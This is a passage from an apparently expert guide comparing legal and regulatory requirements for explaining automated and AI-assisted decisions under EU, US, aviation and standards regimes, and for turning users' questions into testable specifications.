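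The CJEU held that CK has "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result in her case. It used the non-binding Recital 71 to interpret Article 15, which is binding, and reasoned that people can't effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The ruling contradicts the main claim made by Wachter and her co-authors, though the right still covers only decisions under Article 22.

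The judges defined the right as covering "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using the person's data to reach the result. The organisation must explain these concisely and intelligibly, so that the person can understand which of her data it used. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step doesn't meet this requirement. The printout of a hundred decision trees that Berman describes would be neither concise nor intelligible. The complexity of the model doesn't excuse the organisation from explaining it.

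The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is called a counterfactual explanation. An invented letter to CK might read: "We used your age, your address and the time you have lived there. You had lived there for eight months. If it had been two years and everything else had been the same, your score would have been high enough." In a later paper with Chris Russell, Wachter and Mittelstadt had recommended such statements because organisations could give them without explaining the model's inner workings. The Court only said that the Vienna judges "could" find this sufficient, so a lender that sends a counterfactual should also list the data it used.

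The word "actually" matters most to someone choosing a method of explanation, because it makes faithfulness a legal requirement. The Court said that Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain any difference between the favourable result it had reported to CK and the one that led to the refusal. The readable approximations that Rudin criticises would be risky here, because where an approximation disagreed with the model, the lender might describe a calculation that never happened.

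The person affected may not be able to tell whether the explanation matches the model. The Court gave CK access to her own data and to the credit profile created about her, so that she could check them for errors, but it did not order the company to give her everything on the expert's list. A regulator or court will often have to check the explanation against the model.

Article 15 also requires information about the significance and "envisaged consequences" of the processing. The official guidelines that the Court cites recommend giving "real, tangible examples" of these. For a credit score, this would include telling the person that lenders usually refuse applicants who score below a certain value. The requirement covers only what the processing may do to the person, which is narrower than the consequences a doctor wants to know before she changes a dose. The organisation normally has one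 month to answer a request, and can take up to two more months if requests are complex or numerous.

Article 86 requires less in some respects. The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in the procedure, and of "the main elements of the decision taken". Suppose a housing benefit office replies that its system flagged an application as high risk, and that a caseworker reviewed it and refused it because the declared income was inconsistent with the bank records. This reply covers the system's role and the main element of the decision, but doesn't explain why the system flagged the application. If the caseworker had refused it because of the flag, the reasons for the flag would be much harder to leave out, but the wording doesn't settle how fully the deployer must explain the system's output.

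### What the organisation may withhold

Suppliers often object that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data. The GDPR recognises both interests, but under Recital 63 they should not lead to "a refusal to provide all information". In Dun & Bradstreet, the CJEU held that an organisation that considers the information protected must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret was incompatible with this, because a state may not decide in advance what must be weighed case by case.

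Because of the ruling, a supplier's confidentiality clause must allow the buyer to give the model's details to a regulator or court. Otherwise, the buyer may have to break either the contract or the law. The buyer also needs the details of the version that scored the person, which may no longer be running when someone asks.

Article 86 doesn't apply where EU law, or national law that complies with it, restricts the duty to explain. It also applies only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. An applicant refused by a system without human involvement would therefore normally rely on the GDPR, while Article 86 matters most to applicants refused by a person who used a system's advice.

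### When Article 86 takes effect

The AI Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. Shortly before then, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main duties on high-risk systems. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list and 2 August 2028 for those that are high-risk as products, such as medical devices.

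The Omnibus did not delay Article 86, so the right has formally applied since 2 August 2026. It postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The Omnibus's amendments, which follow the Act's numerical order, skip from Article 77 to Article 95, so the wording of Article 86 is also unchanged.

Article 86 looks difficult to enforce before December 2027. It covers only "high-risk" systems, and the rule that makes the systems in Annex III high-risk is in one of the postponed sections, so a deployer could argue that no system yet has that status. A counterargument is that the European Union justified the delay by the lack of technical standards and national authorities, but an office should not need a technical standard to explain why it refused a benefit.

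The second, more serious obstacle is that, under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed date only if the systems' design changes significantly from that date on. Deployers count as operators, so a bank that bought its scoring system in 2026 and never significantly changes its design is exempt on a literal reading, perhaps indefinitely. Later copies of the same type and model are also exempt if the design remains unchanged. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

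A person refused credit today therefore has a stronger claim under the GDPR than under the AI Act, which leaves GDPR rights intact. A buyer would still benefit from writing Article 86's requirements into new contracts now. If the supplier later changes the system's design, the Act will apply to the buyer, who will then have to explain decisions using the information the contract secured.

### Notices in the United States

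Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, have given Americans who are refused credit a right to reasons, whether a person or a program made the decision. The lender must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a completed application, and must either give the specific principal reasons or tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them. If she asks, the lender has another 30 days to answer. Telling her that she failed to reach the qualifying score isn't specific enough.

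The official commentary on Regulation B requires a lender's stated reasons to describe the factors it actually considered or scored, which is close to the European requirement to explain the procedure "actually applied". But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of employment" can be a sufficient reason, although it doesn't tell the applicant whether another six months in the job would have been enough.

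The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency for consumer credit, addressed complex models in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the CFPB's position was that a lender can't excuse noncompliance by saying its technology is too complicated or opaque to understand. Lenders had also been choosing reasons from the checklist on the bureau's sample forms. In a second circular, in 2023, the bureau warned them not to do this if the real reason was different or more specific.

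The CFPB has withdrawn both circulars. Its *Withdrawn Guidance* dates the withdrawal of the first to 12 May 2025, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdraws 67 interpretive rules* (2025) lists the second. The bureau called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", as America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* notes, but said that it should not enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime. This gives lenders limited reassurance, because the circulars interpreted the Act and Regulation B, neither of which contains an exception for models that nobody understands. Applicants can also sue under the Act without the bureau's help.

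Colorado's law covers much more than credit. In 2024 the state passed the first broad American statute on high-risk AI, but it replaced that law before its duties took effect. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the governor signed the new law on 14 May 2026. It will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by x.AI delays it.

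The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies when a system "materially influences" a decision about education, employment, housing, credit, insurance, health care or essential public services. The system's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring or recommending. In principle, the law therefore applies whether or not a human makes the final decision. If the outcome is adverse, the organisation must send the person a plain description of the decision and the system's part in it within 30 days, even if she hasn't asked. An adverse outcome can be a refusal or terms so much worse that they effectively restrict access.

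The notice must also tell her how to request more information, including the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of the personal data it used. She can correct false data, but not scores or predictions. She can also ask for a human to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The bill doesn't explicitly entitle a person affected by a decision to the reasons for the system's output. The 2024 statute would have required the organisation to state the principal reasons for an adverse decision. The bill's definition of human review instead requires the reviewer to be able to understand the principal factors behind the output. The reviewer must also consider the available primary evidence, have authority to overrule the decision, and not default to the system's output. Someone who asks for a review may therefore have her case examined by a person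 who knows why the system scored her badly, without necessarily being told the reasons herself.

The state attorney general could narrow that gap through rules on what the notices must contain, which are due by 1 January 2027 according to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and must first give an organisation 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed. An organisation may withhold trade secrets but must tell the person it is doing so. Lenders can combine the state and federal notices if the result meets both sets of requirements.

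California's privacy agency took a narrower approach in rules approved in 2025, which businesses must follow from January 2027. The rules cover significant decisions in which technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. They don't apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. When the rules apply, consumers can ask about the technology's logic and how the business used the output. Consumers can also opt out, unless the business offers an appeal to a human with power to overturn the decision or another exception applies.

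### Who gets an answer to a second question

Several other countries also distinguish between fully automated decisions and those in which software plays only a part. Quebec's private-sector privacy law covers only decisions based exclusively on automated processing. China's Personal Information Protection Law gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions that have a major effect on them, and a right to refuse decisions made only by automated means. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, isn't limited to fully automated decisions, but it grants explanations only as far as they are technically and reasonably feasible. A separate Korean privacy law gives people rights to refuse fully automated decisions or have them explained. In Canada, a directive that has bound federal departments since 2019 also covers systems that only assist an official, and its duties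 increase with the likely impact.

| Law | Who may ask | What the organisation must give | By when | Human reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Anyone subject to a solely automated decision with serious effects, including a score on which others draw strongly | Data used, procedure and principles actually applied, expected consequences | One month from the request, extendable by two | Human intervention and a chance to contest, if the decision rests on a contract or consent |
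| AI Act, Article 86 | Anyone adversely affected by a decision based on a covered Annex III system | Role of the system and main elements of the decision | No fixed deadline | None in the article |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Refused credit applicants | Specific principal reasons | 30 days from the completed application or from a request for reasons | None |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Anyone with an adverse outcome that a system materially influenced | Decision and system's role without a request; details of the system and data on request | 30 days from the decision for the first notice | Human review, if commercially reasonable |
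| California's privacy rules | Consumers facing a significant decision without real human involvement | Purpose, logic and outcome | 45 days from the request, extendable by 45 | An appeal, if the business offers one instead of an opt-out |
| Quebec's privacy law | Anyone subject to an exclusively automated decision | Notice of automation; on request, data used, reasons and principal factors | Notice no later than the decision | Observations to an employee who can review the decision |
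| China's privacy law | Anyone on whom an automated decision has a major effect | An explanation | No fixed deadline in the article | Right to refuse a solely automated decision |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | People affected by an AI system's output | Main criteria and principles, where feasible | No fixed deadline | None in the provision |
| Canada's federal directive | People about whom a federal department decides | How and why it decided | Depends on the impact level | Information on how to challenge the decision |

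Suppose the refused applicant reads her explanation and asks whether the bank would have approved a smaller loan. In the United States, the federal duty ends with the notice, so the bank doesn't have to answer. Article 86 doesn't provide for follow-up questions either. In Quebec, she can present her case to an employee who is able to change the result. A European lender that fully automates the decision and relies on her contract or consent must let her reach a person and contest it. If a European public agency automates a decision because a statute allows it to, any safeguards are set out in that statute.

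Even these rights only entitle the applicant to a hearing. The employee must consider what she writes but may confirm the refusal without recalculating anything, and no provision in the table obliges the bank to let her question the system itself. She might get her answer from a European lender's first explanation, if it includes a suitable counterfactual. A buyer who wants applicants to be able to ask about the smaller loan afterwards has to require this in the specification.

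## Checking what the person using the system must be given

The loan officer also needs information, because she can't judge advice without knowing its basis. The rules that protect her are separate from the applicant's rights. Some are binding law, while others are guidance on how an authority interprets the law, drafts open to comment, or voluntary standards that bind nobody until a law or contract refers to them. In general, the more precisely a document describes the explanation a user should get, the less binding it is.

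### Interpretable output under the AI Act

Articles 13, 14 and 26 of the AI Act are binding law, although the Omnibus postponed them to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Unlike Article 86, they also cover high-risk medical devices, so they will protect a doctor who uses a dosing program.

Article 13 places duties on the provider, usually the company that developed the system. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The provider must also supply instructions covering the system's purpose, its accuracy and any known circumstances that could affect that accuracy. The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information that explains its output, but only "where applicable", so a provider whose system can't explain anything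 could argue that it has nothing to describe.

Suppose a supplier sells a bank a system that scores loan applicants from 0 to 100, and the manual states that three in ten past borrowers who scored below 40 failed to repay. A loan officer who sees a score of 35 can use the manual to interpret it, but she doesn't know why this applicant got it. The supplier could claim to have satisfied Article 13. The bank could reply that its officer can't use the score "appropriately" if she can't tell whether it depends on an outdated address. The wording allows both arguments, so a buyer who wants reasons for each score should require them in the contract.

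Article 14 concerns the people who oversee the system while it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must deliver the system in a form that enables them to do the following, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much
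- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe halt.

The duty on interpretation takes into account "the interpretation tools and methods available", but does not require the provider to build any. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires the deployer to follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", as well as the support they need.

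None of these articles specifies how much time an officer should have for a case, whether every output needs its own reasons, or whether the system must answer questions. The power to override is the easiest item to build, but including it doesn't show that officers check the advice.

Awareness of automation bias is harder still to verify. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a lack of clear standards for deciding when oversight is effective or when overseers recognise automation bias. A provider could display a warning on the login screen and claim that every user is aware of the problem, even though users can read the warning every day and still accept bad advice.

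The provider also controls only some of the causes of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as sources of the bias. A bank that allows two minutes for each application encourages its officers to accept the score, however well the provider designed the screen. Article 26's reference to "necessary support" might oblige the bank to allow more time, but a regulator would have to decide how much.

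The Act is far more concrete about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two competent people must separately verify and confirm it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Where the rule applies, an inspector can check whether two people confirmed a match, but Article 14 provides no comparable way to check whether a loan officer understood a score.

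### Independent review of medical software in the United States

American law gives makers of medical software a reason to explain its advice, because doing so can exempt them from medical device regulation. Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2016, excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. Makers of excluded software don't have to meet the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) device requirements, which can include getting clearance or approval before sale.

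The statute is binding and sets four conditions, which the FDA calls criteria. The fourth is that the maker intends the software to enable a health care professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that she doesn't rely primarily on them. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the criteria. The guidance is nonbinding, so a maker may use another approach that satisfies the statute.

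One product in the guidance shows how the test works. A program analyses a patient's medical record, including her latest mammogram report, and gives her doctor a list of follow-up options.

| Criterion | The mammogram program | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals or patterns from certain instruments | Uses the radiologist's written report, not the mammogram itself | Pass |
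| 2. Displays, analyses or prints medical information | Analyses the patient's record | Pass |
| 3. Supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional | Lists options for the doctor to consider | Pass |
| 4. Enables the professional to review the basis independently | Describes itself in general terms but doesn't explain the recommendations | Fail |

The program comes close to meeting the fourth criterion. Its labelling, the written information supplied with it, identifies its purpose, intended users and intended patients. The decision isn't urgent, and the doctor has the time and training to assess the evidence. The maker also discloses that it trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and summarises the algorithm's performance.

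FDA nevertheless considers the program a device, for three reasons. The doctor can't tell which items from the record or the radiologist's report the program considered. She doesn't know whether the development and validation data were independent, or how the cases varied by site, breast density and ethnicity, so she can't judge whether the results apply to her patients. Finally, she gets no information about "the key variables that influenced the recommendations".

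To correct the first and third faults, the maker might display a note such as "Ultrasound is listed first because the report describes dense tissue and the record shows that the patient's mother had breast cancer. The record contains no result for a BRCA1 test." This note is invented, but it follows the agency's advice to show relevant patient information and point out missing data. The doctor might know that the patient had the genetic test at another hospital. To correct the remaining fault, the maker would have to publish details of its data, because a message about one patient cannot replace them.

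A program for kidney failure passes more easily in the FDA guidance because it applies published practice guidelines. It lists the guidelines, shows how the patient's details match their criteria for each treatment, and indicates whether any expected information was missing. The doctor can look up the guidelines and disagree with how the program applied them.

Disclosure alone can decide whether a program passes. Two other programs in the guidance rank approved treatments using a database of clinical studies. The program for cancer drugs passes, partly because it supplies the full study reports and identifies the studies that best match the patient. The program for depression does neither and fails. The maker of such a program could change the result by disclosing more, without changing the ranking algorithm.

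These recommendations about content are demanding, but they include no test of whether an explanation is faithful to how the program reached its advice. The maker of the mammogram program could list plausible variables that had little to do with its ranking, and the doctor would have no way to notice. FDA notes that some developers may need usability testing, in which intended users try out the product. Such testing can show whether doctors understand the explanation, but not whether it is true.

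The agency hasn't specified the usability test either. In a town hall published as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), Aneesh Deoras, an acting division director, said the agency had no specific recommendations on what testing would demonstrate compliance, although it might ask a company for such evidence. He also said that software using a large language model may meet the fourth criterion if it sufficiently enables independent review. That answer doesn't settle whether the model's own explanation of its advice would be enough. A fluent account of the model's reasoning gives the doctor nothing she can check, unlike a quoted guideline with a link to the source.

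#### When the doctor has no time to review

The FDA considers software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to fail the fourth criterion, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. It adds that urgency worsens automation bias, which it says includes both following incorrect advice and failing to act because the system gave no prompt. Attaching an explanation to each alert would not prevent the second error, because a doctor can make it without receiving an alert.

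The sepsis alert discussed earlier is a device on this reading, whether or not it displays reasons. Other cases are less clear. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that the agency moved urgency from the third criterion to the fourth but still didn't settle when a decision is "time-critical". The guidance gives an example that fails, a program that predicts a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours. Deoras told the town hall that not every prediction of harm within 24 hours would fail, and that software isn't automatically a device because it is used for intensive care patients. A company unsure whether its product is a device can ask FDA for a determination.

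The January guidance relaxed the third criterion in practice. Software that gives one specific recommendation instead of a list of options still fails that criterion, but FDA now intends not to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. FDA confirmed in March that this policy can also cover a single risk score. The doctor's ability to review the basis for the software's output matters more for these products than before, because she no longer has a list of alternatives to prompt her own thinking.

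Software that fails the fourth criterion can still reach the market as a regulated device, so a hospital shouldn't assume from that status that doctors can review the reasons for its recommendations. The agency may have judged the software safe and effective without finding that they can. The exclusion also doesn't help patients who use such software themselves, because software that makes recommendations to patients or caregivers fails the third criterion, however well it explains them.

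### Aviation and the level of authority

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has written the most detailed account of what a user should get, in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (2024). The paper sets out what EASA expects companies to demonstrate when they seek approval. EASA describes this early guidance as not yet "definitive or detailed", but may refer to it in individual certification projects. The AI Act affects most aviation systems only indirectly, through the European Commission, which must take the Act's requirements into account when it makes aviation rules.

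The paper assigns each system a level based on how it divides work and authority with the user, and the need for explanation depends on that level. Issue 02 contains objectives for Levels 1 and 2, and EASA also outlines what it expects at Level 3.

| Level | Example | Explanation the user needs during operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1A: augmentation | Improved display of nearby traffic | No more than with existing systems |
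| 1B: assistance | Program that recommends a diversion or route | Enough to support the user's own decision |
| 2A: cooperation | Assistant that configures the aircraft for landing | Enough to work with the system on the user's goal |
| 2B: collaboration | Virtual co-pilot | Enough to negotiate and argue towards a common goal |
| 3A: more autonomous | One person on the ground managing several drones | Enough to override the system when necessary |
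| 3B: fully autonomous | Flight without any user | None, because there is no user |

Most decision-support systems belong at Level 1B. As a system takes over more of the work, the user sees less of how it reaches its results, so she depends more on explanations. At Level 3B the user no longer needs them, but investigators still need an account of what happened. Objective EXP-09 therefore requires companies to provide a way to record and retrieve the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards.

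#### Eight objectives for explanations

Objectives EXP-10 to EXP-17 cover what EASA calls operational explainability, the information users get about how the system reached its results. Suppose fog has closed a crew's destination, and a Level 1B program recommends diverting to an airport other than the nearest one.

EXP-10 requires the company to "characterise the need for explainability" for each relevant output. For example, the crew need an explanation for the choice of airport but may not need one for the distance to it. EXP-11 requires explanations to be in "a clear and unambiguous form".

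Under EXP-12, an explanation is relevant if the crew can use it "to assess the appropriateness of the decision / action". EASA suggests that the explanation might include the system's goal, the factors and trade-offs the system weighed, and the sources of its data. For example, the crew might learn that the system recommended an airport for its longer runway despite the higher fuel cost. They might also learn that it used an hourly weather report. If their radar shows a storm over that airport, they then have a reason to reject the advice, which a bare list of important factors might not give them.

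Under EXP-13, the company sets the level of detail according to the task, the situation, the user's expertise and her general trust in the system. Under EXP-14, the user can adjust this level if the system allows it. EASA reasons that a long explanation is of little use in an urgent situation, and that an expert needs different details from a novice.

EASA's treatment of trust is less convincing. It observes that a user who trusts the system might accept less detail, while a distrustful user might ask for more to build trust. A company that followed this pattern would give the least information to the people most likely to overlook an error. EASA also points out that an explanation warning of a malfunction won't increase trust. Whoever writes the requirements should choose the level of detail by how well it helps users tell good advice from bad, rather than by how much it increases their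 trust.

EXP-15 concerns when explanations are given. EASA treats training before a flight as "latent explainability", because users can later use what they learned to interpret the system's behaviour. If a system can lower the landing gear by itself, the crew should know before it does so, since the aircraft will fly differently. In an urgent situation, EASA sees no benefit in a real-time explanation and lets companies give it afterwards. Under the American approach, by contrast, urgent medical software falls under device regulation because there is no time for review.

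Under EXP-16, the company should design the system so that the user can get "upon request explanation or additional details on the explanation when needed". The crew can therefore ask why the program rejected the nearest airport, if that counts as further detail about its recommendation. The objective doesn't clearly cover hypothetical questions, such as whether the advice would change if they waited twenty minutes for the fog to lift. A program could satisfy EXP-16 with a button that reveals a longer version of the same text.

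EXP-17 requires the company to "ensure the validity of the specified explanation" for each relevant output. Of the eight objectives, it comes closest to requiring faithfulness, but it is also the least developed. For most of the others, EASA describes an anticipated means of compliance, which is a way for a company to show that it has met the objective, but it offers none for EXP-17. Without one, a company and an inspector could disagree about whether a feature attribution that matches the model in nine cases out of ten is valid.

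Other objectives in the paper cover situations in which the advice itself may be unreliable. They require the system to monitor whether its inputs stay within the conditions for which the company guarantees its performance, and to estimate its confidence in its outputs. The user's training must cover what to do when the monitoring reports a problem. If the fog over the closed airport falls outside the program's specified conditions, the crew need to know that before they study the program's reasons for its advice.

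#### Arguing with the system

The next group of objectives applies to Level 2B, where the user and the system work out a solution together. At this level, EASA asks for the user to be given consequences as well as reasons.

Under HF-05, which covers complex situations in normal operations, the system should "identify a suboptimal strategy and propose through argumentation an improved solution". EASA expects it to predict the results of the user's actions and to state the outcomes of its alternatives in operational terms such as time, workload and distance flown. The user should be able to see the reasons for a proposal and accept or reject it, and the system must be able to act on a rejection.

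For example, suppose an air traffic controller plans to hold an arriving aircraft at its present altitude until another has passed. The system proposes slowing the second aircraft instead, so that the first can descend continuously. It estimates that this would save fuel and one later instruction but delay the second aircraft by two minutes. The controller rejects the proposal because she knows that the second aircraft has a sick passenger on board. The system should then drop the proposal and plan around her decision. She could recognise the problem because the system stated which aircraft would be delayed. An explanation that covered only the factors behind the proposal might have left that out.

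HF-06 covers abnormal situations, such as equipment failures. The system should share its diagnosis, "including the root cause, the resolution strategy and the anticipated operational consequences". One of EASA's examples is a system that gives aircraft clearances by radio and must recognise when its transmitter has failed. If the system recommends switching off an automated service, it should tell the controller what she will lose, because some effects may not be obvious to her. It must also be able to process her arguments.

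Under HF-08, the system should be able to "propose alternative solutions and support its positions". To do so, it should select which information to present and how. A system designed to support its own position may select information that favours it, and EASA doesn't explicitly require it to present evidence against that position. A buyer should add that requirement, since a controller who is given only the evidence for a proposal is less likely to notice that it is wrong.

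EASA applies these objectives to human-AI collaboration, but a buyer can also use them for a simpler system. A doctor or loan officer who only receives advice can still benefit from a statement of its likely consequences.

#### What the newer drafts change

In November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which began to turn its AI guidance into formal specifications for Levels 1 and 2, with accepted ways of complying. The notice was a draft for consultation and imposed no duties by itself.

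The agency then released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August 2026. According to EASA (2026), it builds on Issue 02 and adds Level 3, where the user may be elsewhere or absent. It also extends the guidance to more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which includes rule-based systems. For rule-based systems, validity may again be easy to show, as it was for MYCIN. EASA's announcement lists no changes to the explanation objectives, but the proposed text can change before publication. A contract that relies on the 2024 objectives should therefore cite Issue 02 and copy their wording, so that a later edition doesn't change what the supplier promised.

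### Standards that provide for questions

Questions from users get more attention in voluntary standards and design guidelines. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, adopted Recommendation F.748.59 on explainable decision-support systems in December 2025. The systems it covers answer questions in expert fields and provide "natural language explanations through interaction with the human users". Like the ITU's other technical recommendations, it is voluntary.

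ITU's design also feeds users' reactions back into the system to improve later responses. But if users rate convincing explanations highly, the system may learn to produce plausible explanations instead of faithful ones. It may also answer the same question differently next month, so an organisation that has to account for a decision needs to keep the answer its employee saw.

IEEE 7001-2021 is the engineering association IEEE's voluntary standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, which can include systems that only give advice. It defines levels of transparency for several groups, including users and accident investigators. For users, the lower levels concern documentation and interactive training. At level 3, the user can ask why the system has just done something and get a brief, immediate explanation. At level 4, she can ask what it would do in a given situation. Level 5 calls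 for continuous explanation that adapts to her needs and circumstances.

A buyer can use these levels to state briefly what she wants. A program that meets only level 3 could tell a doctor why it reduced a dose. The doctor would need level 4 to find out what the program would recommend if the patient's calcium were normal. But a higher level isn't always better, because continuous explanation could distract a nurse or pilot at the wrong moment.

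Two American authorities have older guidelines for systems that advise operators. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Human Factors Design Standard*, which the agency uses for systems it acquires, advises that a decision aid should give a short explanation first, add detail if the user asks, and alert the user when a problem is beyond its capability. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's NUREG-0700 gives similar guidance on computerised support for plant operators. The commission's staff use it to review control-room designs, but it is not a regulation.

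Such guidelines suit a program like MYCIN, which could give further detail by showing the rules it had used. A neural network could respond to a request for more detail with a longer list of attributions, a similar past case or a new calculation, and the user may find only one of these helpful. Requiring a level of transparency or a right to further detail doesn't settle which questions the system must answer, so whoever writes the specification has to find out what users will ask and write those questions down.

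## Turning users' questions into testable requirements

Suppose a hospital buys software that ranks the patients on a ward by how urgently a doctor should review them. The contract states that "the system shall be explainable". The software displays a bar chart of each patient's risk factors, which the supplier considers an explanation and the doctors consider useless. Neither side can prove the other wrong, because the requirement doesn't specify who needs the explanation, what question it must answer, or what would count as a failure. A tester could check a more specific requirement, such as "when the duty doctor asks why one patient is ahead of another, the system shall name the largest difference between them within two seconds". Before anyone can write a requirement like this, they have to find out what doctors ask.

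### Collecting the questions

It helps to watch the work before asking anyone about it. On an evening round, an observer can time how long the doctor looks at the patient list and note when she leaves it to phone the laboratory or ask a nurse. Each interruption points to a question that the list didn't answer. For their home-care study, Meske and colleagues chose nursing staff with different qualifications and language backgrounds. A ward should choose a similarly varied group, because an answer that is clear to a senior doctor may confuse a nurse on her first shift.

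Interviews work best when they concern particular patients. The interviewer can bring a few past cases, including one where the doctor departed from the usual order and one where a patient got worse unexpectedly. The interviewer should show the record as it stood at the time and hide the outcome, since a doctor who knows the patient ended up in intensive care will ask about the signs that turned out to matter. If the software doesn't exist yet, the interviewer can add invented rankings, some plainly wrong, and write down what the doctor wants to know before accepting or rejecting them.

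Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, describe how a team did this for a similar product. In 2020 a technology company and a large hospital were developing a system to predict which patients were at risk of events such as an unplanned hospital admission. The team interviewed nine doctors and research nurses for 45 to 60 minutes each. In the first half, the interviewers asked how they already assessed risk. They then asked them to imagine an AI system that helped, and to say what they would ask it when they saw its prediction for a patient. For each question, the interviewers also asked why they would ask it and what a good answer would look like.

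The nine participants produced 54 questions, between three and twelve each. The team sorted them by type and counted how many people had asked each type:

- All nine asked why a patient's risk was high.
- Six asked what they could do to reduce it.
- Five asked about the data used to train the model.
- Four asked how well the system performed, usually in terms of its limits, such as which patients it might work worse for.

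Follow-up questions revealed that people who asked why a risk was high had different reasons for asking. Some wanted to learn about the patient, while others wanted to choose the next step, decide whether the patient needed more of their time, or judge whether the prediction was reliable. A list of risk factors might satisfy the first group but not the last.

Asking what a good answer looks like also exposed a flaw in the team's first design. For the question about reducing risk, it listed the changes to a patient's data that would most lower the predicted risk. The list included past emergency visits, which nobody can undo. One participant had already warned that advice had to be practical: "I can't be like, calling everyone born in July". The engineers then stopped the program from suggesting factors that can't be changed, and the team linked the rest to resources, such as information about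 a vaccine for patients at risk of pneumonia. The specifier should still treat this answer carefully, because a change that lowers the predicted risk doesn't necessarily make the patient safer.

Liao and colleagues set priorities by counting the questions of each type, though they also suggest that a team could vote on each type's value and feasibility. Counting is a reasonable start, but it undervalues rare questions. A doctor may ask only once a month whether a reading belongs to the right patient, but that question may prevent the most harm. Participants with more experience of AI asked more questions, and a wider range of them, so a first list from newcomers will probably be too short. The specifier should repeat the exercise during a trial of the system.

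### Checking the list for gaps

Published lists of question types can show what the interviews missed. Lim and Dey (2009) compiled an early one for context-aware applications, which adapt to circumstances such as the user's location. In two experiments using scenarios from four real applications, they studied what people wanted to know and then tested whether receiving that information would satisfy them. The resulting types included why the application did something, why it didn't do something else, how it works, what it would do if circumstances changed, and how certain it is. In *Design of an Intelligible Mobile Context-Aware Application*, Lim and Dey (2011) built a design around eight such types. In a related experiment by Lim, Dey and Daniel Avrahami, answers to "why" and "why not" questions helped people understand a system most, while answers to "what if" and "how to" questions added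 little.

*Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) contains a longer question bank for systems that learn from data. It has nine main types of question, illustrated here with invented examples from the ward.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| How | How does the system rank patients in general? |
| Why | Why is the patient in bed 4 at high risk? |
| Why not | Why isn't the patient in bed 9 at high risk? |
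| How to be that | What would have to change for bed 4 to drop to medium risk? |
| How to still be this | How far could her readings improve without changing her risk level? |
| What if | What would her score be if her oxygen level were 95%? |
| Performance | How often does the system miss a patient who gets worse? |
| Data | Which hospitals did the training data come from? |
| Output | What should I do about a score of 72? |

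The way Liao and colleagues gathered these questions limits what can be concluded from the bank. They started with existing explanation methods and worked out which questions those methods could answer. They then interviewed 20 designers and other practitioners at IBM, who recalled what users of their products asked. They acknowledge that no end users took part. The interviews yielded 170 questions, and 124 of them fit the nine types. They set aside 22 of the other 46 as specific to one product and sorted the rest into further categories, including how the system changes over time, what a term means, and what other people's experience with the system has been.

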